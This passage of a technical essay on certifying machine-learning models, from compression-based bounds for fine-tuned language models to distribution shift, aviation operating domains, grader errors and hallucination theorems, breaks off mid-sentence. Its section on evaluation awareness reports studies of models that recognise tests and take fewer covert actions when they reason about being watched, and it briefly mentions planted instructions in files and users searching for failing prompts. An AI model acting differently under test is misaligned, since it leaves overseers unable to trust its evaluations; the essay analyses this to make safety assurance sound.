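Morris and colleagues showed that a change to the weights can also be tiny. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from the singular value decomposition of a frozen weight matrix $W$, which splits the matrix into directions ranked by how strongly it stretches inputs along them. TinyLoRA keeps the strongest few and learns only how to remix them, using combinations of fixed random matrices $P_i$:

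$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

A decoder can compute $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ from $W$ and generate the $P_i$ from a random seed, so the description only needs to include the short list $v$, which many layers can share.

Reinforcement learning with 13 such numbers, or 208 bits, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Morris and colleagues did not compute a generalization bound, but the description-length formula gives a margin of 9.9 percentage points at 95% confidence for the roughly 7,500 training problems. If the model also solves 91% of the training problems, the certified accuracy is about 81%.

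That may not improve on the base model. The paper gives the base model's accuracy as 76% in one comparison and 88.2%, a figure from earlier work, in another. Morris and colleagues also mention evidence that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining. If the models had seen the training problems themselves, the bound would not be valid.

Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with so few numbers, and needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suspect that imitation forces the model to absorb every detail of the example answers, relevant or not. In reinforcement learning, the useful information is in the rewards, which carry at most one bit per attempted answer if answers are marked only right or wrong. If this explanation is correct, models trained by imitation will be harder to certify in this way.

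The size limit also lowers scores more in smaller models. The 7B model averaged 40.3% across six mathematics tests before training, 50.1% with 13 trainable numbers and 55.2% when training could change every weight. A 3B model averaged 32.7% before training, 37.1% with 16 trainable numbers and 48.0% when training could change every weight.

### Turning random answers into a fixed function

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used TinyLoRA to compute bounds for a model with four billion weights. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for example by running unit tests on generated code. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, so the average reward is the accuracy. The generalization bound is a lower limit on that accuracy.

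Random sampling complicates bounds for RLVR. In pretraining, a fixed model has one loss on a given text, but in RLVR it may answer the same prompt correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Calculating its exact success rate on one prompt would require summing over every possible answer of up to 4,096 tokens.

Zhu and colleagues deal with this using the Gumbel-max trick. Let $\ell_v$ be the model's score for token $v$, and let τ be the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Instead of drawing a token from the model's probabilities, add independent random noise $\xi_v$ to each score and take the highest total:

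$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_v \left(\frac{\ell_v}{\tau} + \xi_v\right)$$

If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability it would have under ordinary sampling. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, so their scores at τ = 1 can be written as −0.29 and −1.39. If the noise adds 0.2 to the first and 1.5 to the second, the totals are −0.09 and 0.11, and the second token is chosen. Over many draws, the first is chosen three times in four.

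Once all the noise for an answer is drawn, the answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the adapter. The noise has the same distribution for every adapter, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each one, and the failure probability δ can be divided among the adapters as before. Drawing the noise first mainly simplifies the proof. Ordinary repeated sampling would work just as well for testing a single finished adapter.

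With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true accuracy is then at least

$$\hat A - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2m_0}} - \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(3/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of training prompts and $C$ is the length of the adapter's description in bits. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues measured the accuracy $\hat A$ on a random sample of $m_0 = 4{,}096$ training prompts, with $n = 64$ answers to each. The first penalty accounts for the error from this sampling. The second penalty is the description-length margin plus a small allowance for the randomness of the answers.

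### Progressive RLVR

Training a tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning works poorly because a single reward at the end of a long answer gives little information about which tokens to change. Zhu and colleagues therefore train in stages, a procedure they call Progressive RLVR. They first train a teacher, the base model Qwen3.5-4B with an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 64. The student is the same base model with a TinyLoRA adapter. In the on-policy distillation stage, the student writes its own answers, and training moves its probability for each token toward the teacher's, which provides feedback on every token.

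The student's adapter has 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in total. After training, Zhu and colleagues round each number to one of five levels and use a code that gives common levels shorter descriptions. The result is between 3,426 and 7,987 bits long, at most about one kilobyte. The bound's complexity term depends only on the length of this final description. The teacher can be any size because the theorem covers every student the procedure could have produced.

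Removing distillation made the bounds 15% worse on average, and replacing TinyLoRA with a rank-1 LoRA adapter made them vacuous at every level of rounding.

### What the certified accuracies mean

The experiments covered mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning, and text-to-SQL, which means turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. The last column of the table is calculated from the formula at 95% confidence.

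| Domain | Training prompts | Adapter description (bits) | Total penalty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

Zhu and colleagues report that the bounds exceed the base model's accuracy by 9–51% and are within 6–11% of the student's accuracy. Both ranges are in percentage points. The penalties in the table match the second range as absolute differences. For the first range, the evidence is in an appendix that repeats the text-to-SQL calculation with the training reward. It gives 0.04 for the base model, 0.64 for the student and 0.56 for the bound. The bound is therefore 0.52 above the base model, which as a relative improvement would be 1,300%, far outside the reported range.

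The 6–11 points are the gap between the bound and the student's accuracy on its training prompts, not its measured test accuracy, according to the authors' blog post, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. The bound is the training accuracy minus the penalty, so the gap equals the penalty, whatever the student would score on new prompts. The paper gives no held-out accuracy from the same domain to compare with each bound.

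Such a test would have been easy. Each stage ran for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so the teacher and student together trained on at most 25,600 prompts, less than 6% of each collection. Even counting trial runs at three learning rates, most prompts went unused in training. Testing on 4,096 of the unused prompts would give a held-out bound with a margin of 1.9 points, and the bound would also apply to the teacher, which is more accurate than the student. Zhu and colleagues use the same reasoning when they test a student on labeled prompts from another domain, where the compression penalty no longer applies.

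The compression bound would be more useful to a developer who had trained on every available prompt, but the penalty would then probably be too large. With 10,000 prompts instead of several hundred thousand, the description-length margin for these four adapters would be 35 to 53 points.

The certified student is also weaker than a model produced by ordinary training. It kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and Zhu and colleagues did not compare it with a model trained without LoRA. They acknowledge that nobody has shown such strong compression to preserve accuracy in much larger models. Morris and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, since their larger models needed smaller changes.

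The assumptions about the data may be a more serious problem. Many of the prompts come from public collections, including the widely used MMLU and ARC tests, which Qwen's developers could have included in pretraining. Zhu and colleagues do not mention this among their limitations. The prompts also may not be independent. The 2.5 million text-to-SQL questions cover only 16,583 databases, an average of about 150 questions per database. The bound can reasonably cover new questions about the same databases. For a company with a new database, it would be safer to count each database as one example, which would raise the description-length margin from about 3 points to 41.

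Even if all the assumptions hold, the bound certifies only the share of answers that pass an automatic check. Code can pass its unit tests and still contain a bug, and a wrong query can happen to return the right rows. A certified accuracy of about 56% allows about 44% of queries to be wrong. This bound is non-vacuous and shows real learning, but it falls far short of the third grade for any safety-related function.

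### Changing all the weights, and learned rewards

A bound can cover a change to every weight if the training procedure has few possible outcomes. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2025) uses a procedure called BBoxER that proposes random changes to the model. In the simplest version, it compares each changed model with the best one so far on the whole training set and records only which did better. Each step takes one bit from the data, so after $b$ steps there are at most $2^b$ possible final models, however many weights each step changed.

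For GSM8K, this theory allows about 100 to 150 steps, for which the formula gives a gap of roughly 7 to 8.5 points at 95% confidence. But the model learns little from so few comparisons. After 150 steps, average accuracy rose from 54.97% to 55.24% for Llama 3.1-8B and from 79.98% to 82.90% for Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. These gains are smaller than the permitted gap, so the bound does not show that the adapted model is better than the base model. Although the theorem allows changes to all the weights, the experiments adjusted only about 4,000 to 266,000 parameters because this kind of search scales poorly.

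No published bound seems to give a useful number for a large language model after ordinary gradient training of all its weights. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) includes experiments with language models of one to two billion weights, but trains only a classifier on the frozen models' internal representations of text.

Numerical bounds also seem to be missing for training with a learned reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such a model when no program can check the answer. Zhu's theorem covers any fixed reward with a limited range, so it would formally apply to a reward model frozen before anyone drew the prompts. The theorem would then certify a high score from the reward model, and a separate argument would have to connect that score to people's preferences.

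*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) develops bounds that account for how the language model's answers shift during training. The paper points out that the reward model usually learns from answers by an earlier version of the language model. As the language model changes, it can produce answers that the reward model judges less reliably, and further training then amplifies the errors.

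*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that the gap between the trained model's reward and the best achievable reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof assumes the training data cover the relevant features of the answers and the reward is a linear function of those features. The authors concede that human preferences may be more complicated.

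In *VeriBound*, Rahman and Alsharari (2026) study reward models that judge each step of an argument and learn from the output of formal verification tools. The number of examples these models need grows slightly faster than the complexity of their model class. A reward model with billions of weights could therefore face the same problem that made VC bounds vacuous.

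## When operation differs from the test data

A held-out test shows how often a model errs on new examples from $D$, the distribution that supplied the test examples. An aircraft in service produces images from another distribution, $D'$, and safety depends on the error rate on $D'$.

Even a small difference between operation and the test data can make a good bound insufficient. Suppose an applicant has shown that its runway detector errs on at most 0.08% of images from $D$, and the requirement is 0.1%. If a share $q$ of the images in service are of a kind that never occurred in the tests, the detector could be wrong on all of them, so the applicant can only guarantee an error rate of at most about 0.08% plus $q$. This guarantee meets the requirement only if $q$ is below 0.02%, or one image in 5,000. The applicant cannot use the test set to show that $q is this small, because it contains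 no images of the new kind.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied when an error rate measured in one setting carries over to another. One of their examples is a spam filter that developers train on existing users' email and then give to a new user. For every model $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$, they prove that

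$$R_{D'}(h) \le R_D(h) + \mathrm{div}(D,D') + \lambda$$

where

$$\mathrm{div}(D,D') = \sup_{h_1,h_2 \in \mathcal{H}} \Big|\Pr_{D}[h_1 \ne h_2] - \Pr_{D'}[h_1 \ne h_2]\Big|, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h^* \in \mathcal{H}} \big[R_D(h^*) + R_{D'}(h^*)\big]$$

The first term is the error on the source distribution, here the test distribution. The second, the divergence, is the largest change, from one distribution to the other, in how often two models in the class disagree. The third, λ, is the sum of the errors on both distributions for $h^*$, the model that makes this sum smallest.

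The proof is short. As with a surrogate model, $h$ can be wrong on an operational image only if $h^*$ is also wrong or the two models disagree. The divergence limits how much more often they disagree in operation than on the test distribution. On the test distribution, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $R_D(h) + R_D(h^*)$. Adding these two limits to the error rate of $h^*$ in operation gives the bound.

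An applicant can estimate the source error with a held-out test, and can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell test images from operational ones. If the best such classifier is right 55% of the time on an equal mixture of the two, the divergence is $2 \times 0.55 - 1 = 0.10$, which adds ten percentage points to the bound. For the divergence to add no more than 0.02 points, the best classifier would have to be right at most 50.01% of the time.

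For large networks, even this estimate is unreliable. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most classes, and a worse classifier underestimates the divergence. The estimate also needs a correction for the finite number of images, and this correction depends on the VC dimension. With a VC dimension of one million, reducing the correction to one percentage point takes about ten trillion unlabeled images from each distribution. Even the true divergence can be useless if the class is rich. If the cameras in service leave a faint but consistent noise pattern that the test camera did not, some network can separate the two sets of images perfectly. The divergence is then 1 and the bound is vacuous, even if the noise has no effect on finding runways.

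The applicant has to assume that λ is small. Measuring it takes labeled images from operation, and an applicant that had those could test its detector on them directly. The assumption is often reasonable, because the test team and the pilots usually agree on what counts as a runway. It fails if the labels mean different things, for instance if annotators marked closed runways as runways but pilots need the detector to ignore them, because no model can then do well both on the test data and in operation.

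Developers sometimes train a network so that its internal features look alike in both domains, which reduces the measurable divergence. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that this can be insufficient when no model has a low error on both domains. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that this happens in practice. One such method reduced the divergence, but its features had a much higher joint error than those of an ordinary pretrained network, and developers cannot measure the joint error.

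### Reweighting the test set

If the applicant knows how operating conditions differ from test conditions, it can correct for the difference. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each test example by $w(x) = p_{D'}(x)/p_D(x)$, the ratio of its probability in operation to its probability in the test. The average weighted loss then estimates the operational risk. This requires that the same input has the same correct answer in both settings, an assumption called covariate shift. The bound from Ben-David and colleagues does not need this assumption, because its λ term accounts for differences in the labels.

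Suppose the runway detector's test set has 9,900 clear images with 10 errors and 100 foggy images with 20 errors. The test error is 0.3%. In service, 20% of images will be foggy instead of 1%.

| Condition | Test images | Errors | Share in test | Share in service | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,900 | 10 | 99% | 80% | 0.81 |
| Fog | 100 | 20 | 1% | 20% | 20 |

The weighted error is $(10 \times 0.81 + 20 \times 20)/10{,}000$, or about 4.1%, almost fourteen times the test error.

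The estimate now depends mostly on 100 foggy images. Since a single weighted loss can be as high as 20, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 30 percentage points at 99% confidence, compared with 1.5 points for the unweighted test. The average squared weight is 4.65, so the weighted test is about as informative as 10,000/4.65, or about 2,150, images from the operational distribution. The logarithm of that average is a Rényi divergence, which appears in the error bounds for importance weighting in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019).

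Importance weighting works much better if the team plans for it. With 5,000 clear and 5,000 foggy images, the weights would be 1.6 for clear and 0.4 for foggy, and the margin would be at most 2.4 points. But no weight can correct for conditions missing from the test set, such as wildfire smoke, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. The calculation also treats all fog alike. If the fog in service is denser than in the test, the 4.1% is too low.

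### Worst-case bounds

An applicant that does not know the operational distribution can instead name a set of distributions and prove a bound that holds for all of them.

One such set contains every mixture of some listed conditions. The error rate of a mixture is the weighted average of the error rates in its conditions, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The applicant therefore needs a separate bound for each condition, and must divide δ among them. With 50 conditions, an error limit of 0.1% and 99% confidence overall, each condition requires about 8,500 images without an error, or roughly 426,000 in total. Bounding only the average error rate, with the same limit and confidence, requires about 4,600. The separate bounds hold however often each condition occurs. They also rule out a detector that is excellent on average but useless in low sun.

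Another set contains every distribution $D'$ whose KL divergence from $D$ is at most ρ. For any $D'$ in this set, the operational error rate satisfies $\mathrm{kl}(R_{D'}, R_D) \le \rho$, where kl is the distance between error rates from the PAC-Bayes theorem. For a test error of 0.08% and ρ = 0.01, the operational error could be as high as 0.75%. Yet ρ = 0.01 only allows the share of foggy images to rise from 1% to 2.7%, even if nothing else changes. The bound is so pessimistic because it covers the worst distribution in the set, where exactly the images on which the detector fails become more common.

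The test data does not determine ρ or complete the list of conditions. A worst-case bound replaces the assumption that operation matches the test with the assumption that operation stays within a given set, which is weaker and easier for an expert to dispute. I expect an authority to find the list of conditions more useful than the distance, because an engineer can check whether snow is on the list but cannot judge whether a distance of 0.01 is enough.

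### How aviation tries to fill the gap

Aviation developers address this by specifying the operating conditions, collecting data that match them, and checking in service that they still hold. For example, Cima and colleagues require the design data and operational data for a camera system that detects other aircraft in flight to be independent samples from the same operating space.

The first step is to define the ODD. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose a method for this at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. They start from a description of how people will use the system, define the conditions for the whole system, work out which functions the network performs, and derive the network's ODD from these. They write the ODD as a table, with columns for the distribution of each parameter and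 the sensor that measures it. For the traffic detector, a few rows might look like this:

| Attribute | Include or exclude | Range | Distribution | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | Include | At least 300 ft | Flight records | Radar altimeter |
| Roll angle | Include | −60° to 60° | Flight records | Inertial sensors |
| Time of day | Include | 1 hour after sunrise to 1 hour before sunset | Planned flights | Clock and satellite position |
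| Image brightness | Include | Limits from trial flights | Trial flights | Camera |
| Fog | Exclude | Any | – | None directly |

The first three ranges come from Cima and colleagues, and the other entries are invented.

The table's weakness is that it can omit attributes that affect the system. The DLR method assumes that unlisted attributes have no effect, and developers then have to validate this assumption. Werner and colleagues tried the method on a collision avoidance system whose networks receive a few numbers, such as the difference in altitude between two aircraft. Their ODD was more detailed than those from earlier work on the same use case, but that does not prove it is complete, and a camera image has far more attributes to miss. Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included a helicopter whose rotor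 sits on a cone-like mount, and few engineers would have thought to list cone-shaped objects as a parameter.

The second step is to show that the data cover the ODD. EASA's *Concept Paper*, the 2024 guidance that contains LM-04, treats this as a prerequisite for generalization bounds. EASA calls data complete if they cover all the relevant conditions, and representative if the conditions occur with the right frequencies. To check completeness, it suggests dividing the range of each parameter into intervals and counting the examples in every combination. Ten parameters with five intervals each give almost 9.8 million combinations, so 50,000 images can cover at most 0.5% of them. To check representativeness, EASA mentions standard statistical tests on single parameters, but concedes that these may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background.

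Representativeness and completeness also conflict, because a representative test set contains very little rare weather, while a complete one contains much more of it than occurs in operation. Importance weighting can reconcile them if the applicant knows how often each condition actually occurs in operation.

The third step is monitoring in service. EASA wants the system to check that its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution. The system can check the range on every image, but it needs many images to check the distribution. Detecting a rise in foggy approaches from 1% to 2.7% would take several hundred independent approaches, and the bound would be invalid during all of them. Monitoring the distribution can limit how long an applicant relies on a false assumption, but it cannot prevent the first errors.

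Out-of-distribution detection is used to try to recognize unusual images one at a time. This is hard because a color image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. Engineers therefore reduce it to a short summary, such as its brightness and contrast or the output of another network. If the summaries have the wrong distribution, the images do too, but Cima and colleagues point out that images with the wrong distribution can still have summaries with the right one. For example, rescaling a dark image to normal brightness corrects the summary without restoring the lost detail.

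False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. At ten images a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal images raises about 360 false alarms an hour. If 2% of images are new, the detector must catch 99% of them to keep the ones it misses to 0.02% of all images, the limit in the earlier example. The team can measure the false alarm rate in advance, but it can measure the catch rate only on the kinds of new images it thought of.

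### An ODD for a general-purpose model

A language model accepts any text, and often any file. Its ODD could list the language, input length, file types and subject. The subject is harder to check than a parameter such as altitude, which a sensor can measure, because deciding whether a question is about hydraulic maintenance requires understanding the question. EASA accepts that some parameters have to be defined by meaning, but checking them in service remains a problem.

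The best argument for a narrow ODD is that an authority approves a particular use of a model rather than everything the model can do. For example, an assistant might help mechanics find the right page in the manual of one aircraft type. The operator could offer a form with fields for the component and the fault, restrict the files to the current manual, and block everything else. It could then record a few months of trial use, have experts mark a random sample of the answers, and compute a held-out test bound. The model's ability to write poetry or discuss medicine would not matter, because no such request could reach it.

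The argument against relying on a narrow use is that people will not keep to it. A mechanic who finds an unusual fault will describe it in any field that accepts text, and unusual faults are where a wrong answer is most likely to do harm. If another model decides which questions to admit, the applicant also needs a bound on that model's mistakes. A file such as a maintenance log could contain an instruction that the user did not write but that changes the model's answer. And if the assistant finds pages well, people will soon ask it whether a part is safe to fly.

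A narrow ODD is convincing when software can enforce it, for example with a form and a fixed set of documents. If the boundary depends on users' restraint, the test bound covers only the uses the applicant expected. For a model meant to accept any input, there seems to be no list of conditions from which to draw a representative sample.

### Users who search for failures

An average error rate offers little protection against someone who chooses the inputs. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 makes a model reveal confidential data. A user trying prompts at random would need 10,000 attempts on average, which a program sending one prompt a second can make in less than three hours. The user can then repeat the successful prompt or publish it. Anyone who repeats it gets a failure rate of 100%, although the true risk under $D$ is still 0.01%. In importance weighting, the weight on the failing prompt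 has no useful upper limit.

A bound is still possible if the attacker can make only limited changes to the input. The applicant can replace the loss on each example with the highest loss that any permitted change could cause, then apply Hoeffding's inequality to these worst-case losses. For a camera image, the permitted changes might be small shifts in pixel values. The applicant has to prove that it has found the highest loss, because a different attack might succeed where the ones it tried failed. For text, it is also unclear which changes to permit, since an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt.

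Another option is to sample attackers instead of inputs. If 300 randomly chosen testers each attack the model for a day and none succeeds, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that at most about 1% of such testers would succeed. The bound is meaningful, but real attackers share their methods and may have more than a day, and one success among them can be enough to cause harm.

### Changes that the model itself causes

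Introducing a model can change the distribution its bound depends on. A pilot with a reliable runway detector may attempt approaches in fog that pilots used to avoid. Mechanics who get good answers to simple questions may learn those answers and ask only the hard ones. In both cases, the error rate rises even though the model has not changed.

*Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) applies lemmas from domain-adaptation theory to cases where people respond to a classifier. The operational distribution then depends on the model, so the applicant cannot sample from it before release. The applicant could release the system to a few operators first and use their unlabeled data to estimate the divergence, but the behavior of early users may not predict how people will act once they rely on the system.

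### Models that can tell a test from use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run.

More recently, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger set of 12 models on 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each record, the researchers asked the model up to five questions about the record's origin, chosen because they worked well for that model. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation record gets a higher "evaluation" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each closed-source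 family the newest model scored highest.

The scores measure what models can recognize when asked. Li and colleagues regard them as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, if the models answer honestly. The real records also came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic. However, other methods have given similar results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

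A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a bound only if it changes the model's behavior. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. It also cautions that evaluation awareness may be several partly related phenomena. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

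The assumption that test and operational inputs come from the same distribution fails, though the model can still be a fixed function and the test examples can still be independent. A model can distinguish tests from use only if the inputs differ, so its success is evidence of distribution shift. An AUROC of 0.89 implies that some feature is at least 53 percentage points more common in one set of records than in the other. A bound based only on the distance between the two distributions would have to add at least 53 percentage points to the test error.

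If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, its errors will tend to fall outside the test cases, whereas most kinds of shift give no particular reason to expect this. Such a model could pass 10,000 test cases without a failure, which gives a bound of 0.05% on the failure rate at 99% confidence, and still fail on any share of the cases in service. The same false assurance can arise without any intent, for example when a vision network has learned to rely on a quirk of the test camera.

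Making tests more realistic helps only if it removes every clue the model could use to recognize a test. One approach is to have the model under test rewrite the last reply in a real conversation. Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote the original conversation still affected the scores after they regenerated the last nine messages.

A more reliable method is to select the test cases at random from live use and grade them afterwards. The model cannot treat these cases differently from the rest, because nobody chooses them until after it has answered. The resulting bound covers the period from which the sample came, but the applicant gets it only after the system has entered service. A runway detector can avoid this delay by running on ordinary flights with its output disconnected, since it receives the same images either way. This does not work for a model that acts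 on its surroundings, because it can detect that its actions have no effect.

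## Guarantees for generated text and agent runs

Sampling test cases from live use determines which inputs to test, but someone must still decide which outputs count as failures. This is easy for a runway detector because an annotator has marked the runway in each image. But an essay, a program or a series of actions rarely has a single right answer to compare it with. Hoeffding's inequality and all the other bounds require a number for each output, and their guarantees cover only that number.

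### Choosing the loss

Suppose a maintenance assistant writes answers containing 20 claims each, and each claim has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others. If the loss is the share of false claims, the true risk is 2%. If the loss is 1 whenever an answer contains any false claim, the true risk is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. A loss that counts only claims that could lead to an unsafe repair might give a risk of 0.1%. An applicant could prove a valid bound on each of these risks for the same answers.

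The usual loss for a program is 1 if it fails its unit tests, so the loss misses any bug the tests do not exercise. For a series of actions, the loss has to cover what happened along the way as well as the result. An agent (a language model that carries out a task by using software tools) might order the correct spare part but cancel a colleague's order in the process. A scorer that checks only the new order would count this as a success.

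The loss also determines how a model should treat questions it cannot answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, went through ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses can only gain under such scoring. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. (At $t = 0.75$ they give the deduction as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

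Suppose two hypothetical models are each asked 100 questions. The first answers everything and gets 70 right. The second gets 65 right and 2 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 33. Right-or-wrong grading puts the first model ahead by 70 to 65. With $t = 0.9$, a mistake loses 9 points, so the first model scores −200 and the second 47. This second scoring rule is much closer to what a safety assessor wants, but it loosens the bound. Each question's score now ranges from −9 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so Hoeffding's margin is ten times as wide, and restoring the old margin takes a hundred times as many questions.

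### Errors by the grader

Experts can't read every test answer, so developers often let a program or another language model grade them. Four of the ten benchmarks use language models in this way, and Kalai and colleagues note that such graders may occasionally pass a confident wrong answer. A bad answer either fails the grading or slips through, so

$$\text{true failure rate} \le \Pr[\text{grader fails the answer}] + \Pr[\text{grader passes a bad answer}]$$

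In an invented example, an automatic grader marks 10,000 independent answers and fails 100 of them. The Clopper–Pearson bound on the first term is 1.2% at 97.5% confidence. Experts then recheck 500 randomly chosen answers that the grader passed and find 5 bad. The bound on the second term is therefore 2.3%, also at 97.5% confidence. The applicant can claim, with 95% confidence, a true failure rate of at most 3.5%, although the measured rate was 1%.

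Grading a million answers automatically would reduce the total only to about 3.3%, because the expert checks account for most of it. Even if the experts had found no bad answers among the 500, the second term would still be 0.7%, seven times the 0.1% limit in the hypothetical requirement. The cost of expert time therefore limits the guarantee, however cheap the automatic grading is.

Training the model to score well with this grader can also make the grader less reliable, as with a learned reward model, and the expert checks and the 2.3% then no longer apply. Generalization bounds for the grader, such as those in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, have the same limitation because they cover only answers from the distribution the grader was trained on.

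### Why low log loss does not mean few falsehoods

Scoring a model in bits per token requires no grader, because the right answer is the token that comes next in the text. But this score, the log loss, measures the probability the model assigns to text other people wrote, so it doesn't measure whether the text the model writes is false or harmful.

An extreme case makes the difference clear. Let $p$ be a distribution of documents that are all true, and let $b$ be a distribution of documents that are all false. Suppose a model draws from each with probability one half:

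$$\hat p(x) = \tfrac12\, p(x) + \tfrac12\, b(x)$$

Half of what this model writes is false, but it gives every true document at least half the probability it should have. Its log loss is therefore at most one bit per document worse than the best possible, or 0.001 bits per token for documents of 1,000 tokens.

A log-loss bound could limit how often a model generates false documents if it were extremely tight. By Pinsker's inequality, the rate of false documents from a model $\hat p$ exceeds that of its source $p$ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\|\hat p)/2}$, where the KL divergence equals the model's excess log loss in nats. To guarantee an increase of at most one percentage point, the excess would have to be below 0.0002 nats per document. *Requential Coding* certifies a gap of 0.26 nats per token, or 260 nats over 1,000 tokens. The excess also can't be calculated, because nobody knows the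 best possible loss on natural text.

Training a model to reduce its log loss can make it produce falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove this for arbitrary facts that a model cannot infer from other facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. If a fifth of such statements in the training text occur exactly once, Alan Turing's estimator for unseen events implies that about a fifth of such statements in new text will be absent from the training text.

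A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match how often things occur in real text. It must therefore reserve about a fifth of its probability for statements it has never seen. Nothing in its training tells it which of these are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones. When the model writes text of its own, almost all of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. In a simplified form, Kalai and Vempala's bound holds with 99% probability:

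$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that all of them are true and independent, that each contains at most one such fact, and that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the rest. The third term on the right is small only if there are far more than 300 plausible falsehoods for every fact, which is realistic for invented citations. But each birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so the term is 0.82 and the bound is vacuous.

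Kalai and colleagues removed this weakness and extended the result to models that receive prompts and may answer "I don't know". They start from the observation that anyone can use a language model to classify responses, by calling a response valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that the model's error rate when generating is at least about twice the error rate of this classifier, minus its miscalibration. Where the training data have no pattern, the classifier must often be wrong, and so must the model. For $N$ training examples about arbitrary facts, with probability at least 99%,

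$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{share seen once} - \frac{2}{\text{wrong answers per question}} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \text{miscalibration}$$

With 100 million examples about birthdays, a fifth of them about people mentioned only once, a perfectly calibrated model gives a wrong date in at least 18% of its answers. With a million examples, the theorem's lower bound drops to 7.7% because the third term is larger.

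Training for log loss tends to remove the miscalibration that would let a model avoid this bound. If a model is miscalibrated at the classifier's threshold, multiplying the probabilities of all the responses the classifier calls valid by some common factor other than 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, reduces its log loss. A training algorithm that keeps reducing the loss should find this improvement.

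These theorems apply to base models, before any post-training, and do not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors, though its log loss on ordinary text would be very high. Post-training moves models partway toward this behavior, and GPT-4 was less well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after post-training. The theorems also give no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic or about facts that appear many times in the training data. But they do show that low bits per token is not evidence of truthfulness, so a guarantee about truth has to come from graded outputs.

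### Sets of candidate answers

Conformal prediction, one of the supplements that MLEAP recommended, can provide such a guarantee by returning a set of answers instead of a single one. Its usual form, split conformal prediction, takes $n$ calibration examples with known answers and gives each a score that is higher the worse the correct answer fits the model's output. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$ as a threshold. For a new input, the set contains every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

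The proof needs only symmetry. If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so

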